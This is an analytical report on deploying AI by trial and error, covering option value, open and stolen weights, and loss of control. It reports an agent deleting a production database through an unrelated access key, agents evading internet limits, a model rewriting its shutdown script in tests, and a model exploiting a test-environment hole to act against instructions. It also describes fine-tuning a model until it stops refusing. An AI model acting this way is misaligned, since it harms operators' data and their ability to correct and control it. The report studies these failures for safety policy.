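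That law has a safeguard against gradual decline. American companies can often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* requires the comparison to use the version that regulators originally cleared or approved. Otherwise each new product could be slightly worse than the last and still pass. NASA's engineers had no such fixed standard when they compared each damaged O-ring with the damage they had already accepted.

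A plan like this might have helped with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI would have had to list the new reward from users' ratings and consider what else it might encourage. Since its staff already knew that flattery was a risk, writing this down could have led somebody to propose a test. But the method works best for narrow products. A specialist can usually tell whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, while no similar test covers all the advice a chatbot gives. The developer of a general-purpose model may also be unable to list what will change, because one training run can alter the model's behaviour in many ways.

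### Conditions for a fast trial

Trying first and correcting later is reasonable if the trial meets five conditions. The exposure formula suggests most of them, and the cases show how each can fail.

Each possible harm has to be small enough to accept. A 1% rollout cuts the expected number of harms by 99%, but it does not make any of them less severe. The developer should therefore identify the worst thing the new version could do, including to outsiders, and show what would limit it. A promise that the worst is unlikely is not enough, because a short trial provides very little evidence about rare events.

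Somebody also has to notice the harm quickly. The number of days until reversal includes the time people take to detect the harm, decide what to do, and complete the withdrawal. In the first example, a 1% rollout causes ten harms a day, or 40 in four days. If the developer took 54 days to notice, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, the same rollout would have caused 540 harms by then. Fast detection also requires the right measure. OpenAI collected plenty of data on the GPT-4o update within hours, but much of it recorded how much people liked the flattery.

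A team must be able to undo the effects of a change as well as the change itself. It can test this before release by deliberately causing a harmless failure and then restoring everything the product affected. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty file in minutes, but testing this on one crashed computer would have shown that withdrawing the file did not repair the computer.

The people at risk should agree to the trial, or at least bear no more than a fair share of the risk. Volunteers for an early version have agreed to it, but ChatGPT's ordinary users had not agreed to the update, because OpenAI did not announce it. Pedestrians near a driverless car cannot consent, nor can a stranger whose website an agent visits. A public body can set limits on their behalf, as the FDA does for patients. Fairness also requires that outsiders face no more danger than they would without the trial, and that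 the same city or group of customers does not always go first.

Finally, it must be possible to stop the trial without first proving that it is dangerous. An automatic limit is best for harms that software can count. For other harms, the authority to stop should belong to a person whose deadline does not depend on the trial continuing and who will not be penalized for a false alarm.

| Trial | Bounded harm | Quick detection | Working reversal | Consent or fair exposure | Authority to stop |
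|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's update | No, it reached all customers at once | Yes | Not for crashed machines | Customers could not delay it | Yes, but only used after full release |
| GPT-4o update | Not for vulnerable users | About two days | For the model, not for advice people had followed | Users were not told | Testers' doubts did not block it |
| AISI's July test | No, agents had the open internet | Only after agents had acted | Not for messages already sent | Outsiders had not agreed | Yes, within an hour |
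| Waymo's taxis | Usually a few people per crash | Yes, for crashes | The company can stop the cars but cannot undo injuries | Passengers agree, pedestrians cannot | The company and regulators |

Hardly any trial meets all five conditions perfectly, but a company can sometimes make up for a weakness. It can expose fewer people if it cannot detect problems quickly, and require a person to approve any action it cannot reverse. Waymo cannot undo an injury, but regulators have a good reason to accept the risk because its cars replace human drivers, who injure more people. AISI had no comparable reason to expose strangers to its agents, because it could have given the agents the tools they needed without opening the whole internet to them.

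The pharmacy can experiment freely on its disposable database, where mistakes do almost no harm. It can also let the agent sort customers' forms if staff check a sample every day and keep the originals. It should not test whether the agent will delete the live prescriptions, even at one branch, until someone has restored the backup and confirmed that it works.

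## How irreversibility changes the decision to try

The pharmacy has to manage without the agent while it tests its backup. In 1974, economists working on environmental policy showed that comparing only average costs and benefits can fail as a guide when a decision is irreversible. A company that relies on this comparison may wrongly see the delay as waste, because an agent worth using next month is usually worth using today.

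Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. According to Linnemer's *Man of Merit* (2026), Henry combined theory of this kind with detailed case studies of environmental decisions.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. The value of the crops is fairly predictable, but nobody knows whether the forest contains useful genetic material. Farmers can't bring the forest back if they clear it now and biologists later learn that it held something useful, but if they wait, they can still clear it after biologists have looked and found nothing. An ordinary analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever. It leaves out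 the option of waiting to learn more before choosing, so it undervalues leaving the forest alone for now.

Fisher (1997) explained in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing a decision is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime and can still act on what they learn.

### Two periods and one permanent loss

Suppose a developer has a new system that could be useful for two periods but has a 10% chance of being unsafe. A safe system produces benefits worth 10 in each period, while an unsafe one produces none and causes a single permanent loss of 100 as soon as people use it. Researchers need one period to find out whether the system is safe, and they can do this without anyone using it.

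- Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the developer will deploy in the second period only if the system is safe.
- Never deploying is worth 0.

A developer who considers only "now" and "never" will deploy, since 8 is more than 0. But waiting is better still, because it gives up an expected benefit of 9 in the first period and avoids an expected loss of 10.

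That difference of 1 would be the same if the system stayed useful for 50 periods, because the developer would still lose only one of them by waiting. If the research took two periods, the developer of a long-lived system would give up 18 to avoid the same expected loss of 10, and should deploy at once. Even when the research takes one period, waiting is better than deploying now only if the research catches more than nine in ten unsafe systems.

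The option to wait also lowers the acceptable risk of deploying immediately. A developer who had to deploy now or never would deploy if the chance that the system is unsafe were below 17%, but one who can wait for the research should deploy immediately only if that chance is below about 9%.

Now suppose the developer could repair most of the damage, so that the loss is only 20, and then stop using the system. Deploying now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, while waiting would still be worth 9, so it would be better to try the system and withdraw it if it failed. Deploying now is better for any loss below 90, even a permanent one, so irreversibility is a reason to wait only if the unrecoverable loss is large enough.

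### What the option to wait is worth

*Quasi-option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines it by comparing two decision-makers who both wait, only one of whom expects to learn something.

In the example, the developer who learns gets 9. The developer who learns nothing faces the same 10% risk in the second period, with only one period of benefits left. Deploying at that point would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so she never deploys and gets 0. The quasi-option value is the difference, 9.

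Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can build a factory has something like a financial option, the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. It can wait to see whether the price of its product rises before it commits money. Their option value is the difference in value between the firm's best plan if it can wait and its best plan if it must invest now or never. In the example, these plans are worth 9 and 8, so the option value is 1.

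Quasi-option value measures what a developer gains from learning if it waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures how much better off the developer is with the option to wait than without it. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the two measures are different, contrary to Fisher's argument that they were equivalent, and Traeger worked out the general relation between them.

The Dixit-Pindyck value and the quasi-option value lead to the same decision if people use them correctly. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value means that waiting is better, but a developer who finds a positive quasi-option value still has to compare it with the value of deploying now. When the loss is only 20, for example, a developer who waits without learning would deploy in the second period and get 7, while one who learns would get 9. The quasi-option value is therefore 2, but deploying now is still better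 because it is worth 16. The OECD prefers to reserve the name "quasi-option value" for the gain over the best immediate choice, which is 1 in the original example, so readers should check which definition an author used.

Few such figures exist for real decisions. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified preserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but the effect was considerably smaller than that of ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a much larger effect in a small survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation people implicitly wanted for deciding now, instead of a year later with better information, was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

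The result is also less general than the forest and the two-period example suggest, because the choice in both is all or nothing. If people can choose how much to develop, the prospect of learning does not always make it better to develop less now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

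### When only use can teach

Researchers cannot always determine in advance whether a system is safe. If the only way to find out is to use it, a developer who waits one period learns nothing and then faces the same risk with less to gain. The OECD makes the general point that delay achieves nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

The developer could instead run a pilot with 1% of users in the first period, and deploy to everyone in the second if the system proves safe. We assume for now that the pilot always shows correctly whether the system is safe. If harm is proportional to the number of users, an unsafe system causes a loss of 1 in the pilot instead of 100, and the plan is worth 0.9 × (0.1 + 10) − 0.1 × 1 = 8.99. This is almost as good as waiting for perfect research.

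But if even the pilot can cause the whole loss, the plan is worth 0.9 × (0.1 + 10) − 0.1 × 100 = −0.91. The pilot then carries the same risk as a full release but provides only 1% of the first period's benefits.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 |
| Deploy to everyone now | 8 |
| Wait for research that settles the question | 9 |
| Wait without learning, then deploy | −1 |
| 1% pilot, harm in proportion to users | 8.99 |
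| 1% pilot that can cause the whole loss | −0.91 |

The best size for the pilot also depends on how harm grows. If a share *x* of users take part and harm is proportional to *x*, the plan has an expected value of 9 − *x*, so the developer should choose the smallest pilot that still gives a reliable answer. If a pilot of any size can cause the whole loss, the expected value is 9*x* − 1, which is highest, at 8, when everyone takes part. A developer who considers only expected value should then deploy to everyone, while one who thinks 8 is too little for a 10% chance of disaster should deploy to nobody.

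Staged rollouts give almost no protection against a harm that a single use can set off in full. For example, releasing a few animals of an invasive species can establish it across a continent, so keeping the first release small does not limit the harm.

Economists have come to different conclusions about genetically modified crops partly for this reason. The OECD cites Wesseler (2000), who suggested that postponing the crops' introduction in Europe had value. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses the release of modified organisms to illustrate the opposite case, in which people can learn only by making an irreversible commitment and the usual reason for holding back may disappear. Both can be right. A country can learn a good deal by waiting if farmers elsewhere already grow the crop, but the first country to grow it can't learn from other countries' experience.

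A developer whose smallest trial could cause the whole loss should therefore look for evidence that does not come from use, such as laboratory work or a mathematical proof. In the example, research that settled the question within one period would be worth up to 1 even to a developer who was otherwise ready to deploy, and up to 9 to one unwilling to take the 10% risk.

### A small risk taken a hundred times

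The example has only one release, but most developers make many. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing ruin, meaning a loss that ends the series. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 100 releases is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A company that released one version a week would make 100 releases in less than two years.

| Chance of ruin per release | Chance of surviving 10 releases | 100 releases | 1,000 releases |
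|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A manager who evaluates one release at a time can easily underestimate the loss from ruin. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of ruin, a success is worth 2, and ruin loses 100. Each release then has a positive expected value of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98, so the manager approves every one. But the loss should include the benefits of all the future releases that ruin prevents, so 100 may be far too low. At a 1% risk per release, the company would average 99 successful releases before ruin. If working at half the speed cut the risk to 0.1%, it would average 999.

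The risk also adds up across developers. If ten developers make ten releases each, and any failure would ruin them all, their chance of survival is again 37%. Each developer, looking only at its own releases, would estimate it at 90%.

The 37% assumes that every release brings a new risk of the same size. Risk may instead fall as developers learn. If each success taught them enough to halve the risk of the next release, they would have about a 98% chance of surviving any number of releases. If the 1% were instead a single doubt about the whole technology, the first release would settle it. Developers who survived that release could make the other 99 safely, so their chance of surviving all 100 would be 99%.

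Releasing a newly trained model is more like taking a fresh risk than releasing a small correction to a conventional program is. A clean record also does not show that the risk is falling, because a developer who runs a constant 1% risk of disaster with each release still has a 37% chance of completing 100 releases without one.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

The best-known rule for such decisions is the *precautionary principle*. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) trace its appearance in international treaties to the mid-1980s. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Gollier and colleagues see the principle as one response to a gap in the theory of risk, which had few good rules for dangers that people are still learning about.

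People use the name "precautionary principle" for rules of very different strength. Critics quoted in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) call the weak versions trivial, because nobody thinks a government needs certainty before it takes precautions. The Rio wording would allow the developer in the example to wait, but would not help the developer choose between a plan worth 8 and one worth 9.

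A strong version forbids the system until someone proves it safe. In the example, that leads to the right decision as long as the research takes only one period. But it would require the same wait even if the system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe. Deploying now would then be worth 19.88 and waiting 9.99, so the developer would give up about 10 in benefits to avoid an expected loss of 0.1.

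Wildavsky objected to trial without error because avoiding change has its own risks, and his objection applies to the strong version. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that because there are risks on all sides, universal precaution would logically forbid every imaginable step, "including no step at all". For example, a government that banned a new vaccine as a precaution would risk harm from the disease.

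The objection can reverse the decision in the example. Suppose that a permanent loss of 2 will occur unless a safe system is in use during the first period. Waiting is then worth 7 and deploying immediately is worth 7.8, so the developer should deploy. A fairly small loss from inaction changes the decision because the two plans were close in value. If the unsafe system could cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the loss from inaction would have to exceed 101 to justify deploying immediately.

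So critics who point out that inaction also carries irreversible losses have to show that these are comparable in size to the losses from acting. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American group that defends precautionary regulation, makes this reply. It accepts that replacing offshore oil drilling with nuclear power would exchange one set of risks for another, but argues that saving energy would avoid some of the drilling while creating "no appreciable risk" of its own. That is probably too optimistic, since few policies are free of risk. Still, the group is right that two sets of risks can differ enormously.

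In climate policy, both acting and waiting can have irreversible consequences. The OECD notes that money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, which is a reason to wait for better science. But warming in the meantime may be irreversible too. Governments therefore have to estimate both losses to judge which matters more, often without reliable probabilities for the worst outcomes.

Neither critic rejects all precaution. Wildavsky made an exception for some large-scale harms, and Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) describe a society whose people fear that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. They write that such a society would need to anticipate difficulties from which it could not recover. They were describing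 a loss of public confidence as much as a physical danger, so they do not say when such fears are justified. But they make the need to anticipate depend on whether the society could recover, much as the example does.

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, discusses a narrower rule that he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which people pay a premium to preserve the status quo and keep their options open while they learn more. This rule is much easier to defend than a ban on anything unproven, because it allows people to ask whether the premium is too high. In the example, the premium is the 9 in benefits that the developer gives up to avoid an expected loss of 10.

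The rule also gives whoever imposes a delay a reason to pay for research. If nobody studies the system during the delay, the developer gives up the same 9 and learns nothing.

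## Which AI failures cannot be undone

In the two-period example, the developer knows whether a loss will be permanent. With real AI systems, people often find out only when they try to repair the damage. A failure is *irreversible* if nobody can repair its harm, or nobody can withdraw its cause, soon enough to matter. If a pharmacy loses its prescription records and recovers them after a month, that is too late for a patient who needed insulin in the first week.

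Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any new rules to target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harms. To apply that test, regulators have to know what makes a failure irreversible:

- The developer may do something it cannot take back, such as publishing a model for anyone to copy.
- The system may do something nobody can take back, such as deleting the only copy of a database.
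- The harm may continue after somebody switches the system off, as it would if a model had already given out the design of a weapon.

### Publishing a model's weights

A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can therefore use the corrections that O'Brien and colleagues propose, from barring certain users to a full shutdown. It can apply many of them quickly and relax them later. Shutdown itself can range from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

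Their framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. The publisher can take its own copy off the internet, but it cannot delete other people's copies or make those people install a correction. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the files. They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on new examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA warned that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights.

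Nobody can recall an open model, so its developer has to look for the worst uses before release. In August 2025, before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, then trained one version to solve biology problems with a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges.

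The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. No version of the model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

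Wallace and colleagues also estimated the *marginal risk*, the danger that the release would add to that already posed by existing models. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. The researchers did not retrain the other models, so the real difference between those models and the retrained gpt-oss may have been smaller than it looked.

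These tests could not establish the worst misuse the model will ever allow. The researchers used fairly small sets of training data and simple tools, while attackers can keep trying for years with methods not yet invented. If someone finds a better way to misuse a hosted model, the developer can tighten its limits, but OpenAI cannot do that with gpt-oss.

Marginal risk is also a poor standard on its own. If developers may publish any model that scores up to 4 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous abilities, ten releases could raise the best open model's score by 40 points, although no single release would make much difference. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider absolute risk too. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake with the shuttle's O-rings.

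DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, adopted a policy in December 2026 that uses both standards. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control:

- DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the strongest open model.
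- A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval.
- A model that reaches the global frontier needs documented evidence that it is safely below what the company calls its red lines.

DeepSeek tests models it is considering publishing without the filters of its hosted service, because people who download a model can run it without them. This is sensible, but the lowest tier still allows more dangerous models as other developers publish stronger ones. The red lines are based mainly on expert judgement, and DeepSeek would document the safety margin internally, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check the margin. The site also cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, which found published safety-test results for only 3.6% of the models.

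*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that hosting a model and publishing it need separate approvals, which may be the most useful part of the policy. DeepSeek could host a new model for several months before deciding whether to publish it. Waiting would be valuable because DeepSeek could learn how people misuse the model while it can still choose not to publish it.

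### What open models are good for

A company can run an open model on its own machines and adapt it without asking the developer. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that open weights also lower prices, because any firm with servers can offer the same model. It wants leading American developers to publish capable models regularly, once they pass independent risk evaluations. The bank Revolut says it cut coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*

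Open models can help defenders too. Philip Rathle, an executive at the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face used them against OpenAI's agents because it could not access sufficiently capable frontier models. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation said that people can fix the flaws they can see. But a fix protects only those who install it, and an attacker can keep the old version.

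Guillaume Princen, a senior executive at Anthropic, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Microsoft and NVIDIA answer that openness alone does not determine a system's risk. All three companies have a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and NVIDIA sells chips that run both hosted and open-weight models.

Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's main means of correcting it, so the developer needs stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model than before hosting it. A weak open model may still well be safer than a powerful hosted one. OpenAI's evidence for gpt-oss was reasonably good because the model was no more capable than models already in use. The same kind of evidence would not justify publishing the first model to reach a dangerous level of capability.

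### Stolen weights

Theft, like publication, puts a model beyond its developer's control, but the public gets none of the benefits and the developer may not know about the theft. A leak can also end the developer's control. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers.

The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an AI developer's safety policy, calls for encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access by staff, and guarding against insiders. The policy requires these measures only for models at least as capable as some open model, presumably because a thief would gain little from a weaker one.

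A stolen model can also make a hosted one harder to protect. In one hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to find ways around the filters of another company's hosted model. That company cannot fix the holes fast enough and has to withdraw its product. The last reliable chance to prevent this is before the thief copies the weights, because afterwards the police might recover one copy without knowing how many others exist.

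### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

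The agent found an access key in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletion. The agent used it to send one delete command to Railway's API, the interface that programs use to give the company instructions. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume. The most recent backup Crane could still use was three months old.

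The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their records from payments, calendars and emails.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed on Railway's blog that PocketOS had all of it back. The deletion turned out to be reversible, but the recovery came too late for Saturday's customers, and nobody at PocketOS had known whether it would happen.

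When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Crane called this a confession. The explanation is plausible, but a model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The access key, the immediate deletion and the location of the backups are better places to look for fixes.

Railway had a warning eleven days earlier, on 13 April, when another customer apparently lost a database through the same API. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, while customers who used the website had 48 hours to cancel a deletion. The thread does not show whether an agent sent the delete command. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API only after PocketOS lost its data.

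### Making an agent's actions reversible

Permission limits prevent the action. If Railway had offered a key that could change only web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete anything. Crane had also relied on written instructions not to run destructive commands, but these did not stop the agent.

A confirmation step leaves the decision to a person. It has to go through a channel the agent cannot access, because otherwise the agent could confirm its own request. Crane suggests a text message or a separate approval. People who confirm dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, so this step is best reserved for actions that are hard to reverse.

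A delay before an action takes effect gives people time to cancel it. Crane noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been long enough. The same delay would not have helped with the false police tip, which Anthropic took 72 days to notice.

Backups allow recovery when all this has failed, provided they are recent, stored separately, and beyond the agent's reach. A company that backs up its data every night loses about a day's work at most. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes a later loss at Railway, in which a customer deleted data with a command inside the database. The command left the storage volume in place, so a delay on deleting volumes would not have helped, but a backup would have. A reply in the thread said that Railway could do nothing without the customer's own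 backups. The customer objected that Railway had used its off-site disaster backups to recover PocketOS's data.

Messages and payments need similar protection. An email system can hold an agent's message for ten minutes before sending it, but once someone has read it, the sender can only send a correction. A bank may be able to reverse a transfer if the recipient has not yet moved the money. Daily spending limits reduce the loss when reversal fails, but an agent limited to $500 a day can still lose $36,000 if nobody notices for 72 days.

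### Help with a biological weapon

Switching off a model does not retrieve the information it has already given out. If a user asks a hosted model for help with a dangerous pathogen, the developer can block the answer or close the account. O'Brien and colleagues point out that once the user has received a design and circulated it widely, the developer can no longer contain that incident. The developer can still change the model so that other users cannot do the same.

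This harm is projected, and the evidence for it comes mostly from tests. By August 2025 OpenAI was already treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The retrained gpt-oss stayed below that level. It beat human experts on one written test about creating biological threats but was worse than they were at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in the model's original training, with no clear effect on its abilities, so removing dangerous knowledge this way may be difficult.

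Written tests don't show whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work. They also go out of date quickly. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

The developer's last chance to prevent a model from helping with a biological attack is before publishing an open model or before a hosted model answers. After that, people outside the AI industry may still be able to stop the attack, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA. Once someone releases a contagious pathogen, doctors can limit the outbreak, but any deaths are irreversible.

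### Attacks that spread

AI agents have already carried out serious cyberattacks, as the breach at Hugging Face showed. OpenAI could stop that attack because the agents were running on its own systems. The victim of such an attack can rebuild its servers and replace stolen passwords, but it cannot be sure that every copy of its stolen data is gone.

A harder case is a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that AI models anyone can download could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang consider this more concerning than the Hugging Face breach. Such a worm would not need a hosted service, so no AI company could stop it by closing an account.

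The demonstration shows that such a worm is possible, but not how far it would spread or how much damage it would do. A large outbreak is still a projection. Defenders could best stop one by disconnecting the infected machines before the worm left the first network. After that, they would have to clean and repair machines across many organisations, some of which might not know their machines were infected.

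### When operators lose control

Temporary loss of control has already happened. OpenAI's agents evaded limits on their internet access for days in July 2026, but the company still controlled the computers and could shut the agents down. There is no known case of operators permanently losing the ability to stop an AI system.

Some models try to interfere with shutdown in tests. ChinaTechNews reports an evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. The 40% figure is more relevant to downloaded copies, which people can run without those safeguards. However, these attempts do not show that the model could prevent a real shutdown, because an operator who can cut the power can stop it even if the script fails.

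Developers' own assessments are more reassuring. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rates that model's loss-of-control capabilities as "moderate or lower", but this is one company's judgement of one model and is weak evidence about later or more capable systems.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that secretly takes over computing power from other copies of itself. An automatic limit suspends access for most customers, and the security team shuts the model down completely before dawn, without waiting to wake the chief executive. The shutdown works because the team has the authority to act and the model has not copied itself to outside computers.

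People can therefore correct the system only while they control every machine that holds its weights and can switch those machines off without its cooperation. If the system copied its weights elsewhere, its operators would be in much the same position as if the weights had been stolen, except that the copy could also act on its own. Researchers disagree about whether operators would get a usable warning first.

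### Too useful to switch off

A developer may be technically able to withdraw a model but find it impractical. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They expect shutdown to become harder as more people use models for important work, and warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths.

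This is mostly a projection for AI models, but PocketOS's customers had trouble running their businesses after losing ordinary software for a single day. A developer whose contracts promise near-constant availability may also restore a dangerous model too soon because it wants to avoid paying compensation. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts include exceptions for such emergencies.

Open weights reduce one kind of dependence on the developer, because a hospital with its own copy of a model can keep working after the developer withdraws it. But the hospital can also keep using a version that the developer withdrew for a good reason.

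Dependence has no obvious moment of failure, so the last chance to correct it is easy to miss. The pharmacy can switch off its agent if its staff still know how to process prescriptions themselves. If it dismisses those staff, it may need months to hire and train replacements. It could test whether it can still manage without the agent by running one branch that way for a day every few months. If the branch can't manage, the pharmacy should restore its ability to work without the agent before giving the agent more tasks.

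### How long each failure can be corrected

| Failure | Means of reversal | Time available | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model behaves dangerously | Restrict it, restore an earlier version or shut it down | While the developer controls access | Whatever it did before the correction |
| A developer publishes dangerous weights | None for copies already downloaded | Until the first download | People can go on using and altering the model |
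| Somebody steals the weights | Recover the copy, if anyone can find it | Until the thief makes more copies | Secret use of the model, possibly for years |
| An agent deletes data | Cancel the deletion or restore a backup | 48 hours at Railway for storage volumes, or as long as a backup survives | Lost business and any work since the backup |
| An agent sends a message or payment | Cancel or correct the message, or reverse the payment | Until someone reads the message or moves the money | Actions people took because of the message, and unrecovered money |
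| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Block the answer, or stop the person from making the weapon | Until someone releases the pathogen | Illness, deaths and a design that may still circulate |
| An AI-driven cyberattack spreads | Disconnect, clean and repair machines | Best before it leaves the first network | Stolen data and machines that nobody has cleaned |
| Operators lose control of a system | Cut its power or network connection | While people control every machine that holds its weights | Potentially unlimited, because nobody can correct it |
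| People come to depend on a system | Restore an alternative, then withdraw the system gradually | While the necessary skills and alternatives survive | Disruption, and continued harm until withdrawal |

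## The dispute over making AI safe by trial and error

AI developers can correct a system only while they control it, so they need to find its faults before they lose that control. OpenAI thinks most faults will appear in time if developers release systems in small steps and learn from each release, a strategy it calls *iterative deployment*. Critics accept that this works for ordinary faults but doubt it will work for a system that can stop people from correcting it.

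### OpenAI's case for small steps

In 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version because people might misuse it. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company then expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do mental work at least as well as people, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that view, developers could do little beforehand except practise caution. OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and therefore considers using each system the best way to learn how to make the next one safe.

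Using a model can reveal faults that tests miss. In 2026 OpenAI's staff began using an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it handled a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a messaging service, but the challenge's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a hole in its test environment and then submitted its results on GitHub.

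OpenAI paused the model and built new tests from this and similar incidents. It also added a monitor that checks whole sessions rather than each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. But OpenAI could not take back the submission, because other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. That did no harm, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous discovery either.

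OpenAI also defends small steps in *Our approach to AI safety*, arguing that people need time to adjust to more capable AI. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) adds that a gradual transition lets governments regulate while the stakes are still fairly low, and that releasing weaker versions first reduces the number of "one shot to get it right" situations. So OpenAI agrees with its critics that such situations are dangerous, but thinks it can avoid most of them.

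If the risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might restrict a model to trusted users, or release tools the model had made instead of the model itself. But Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that the company was leaning towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

Brundage also thought OpenAI had misdescribed its own history, because it had released GPT-2 iteratively, publishing four successively larger versions over nine months. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues that the fears about GPT-2 look silly now, but that OpenAI tested them while it could still hold back the full model. He supports iterative deployment for current systems, provided developers also use it to work out when to stop.

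### How slowly AI spreads

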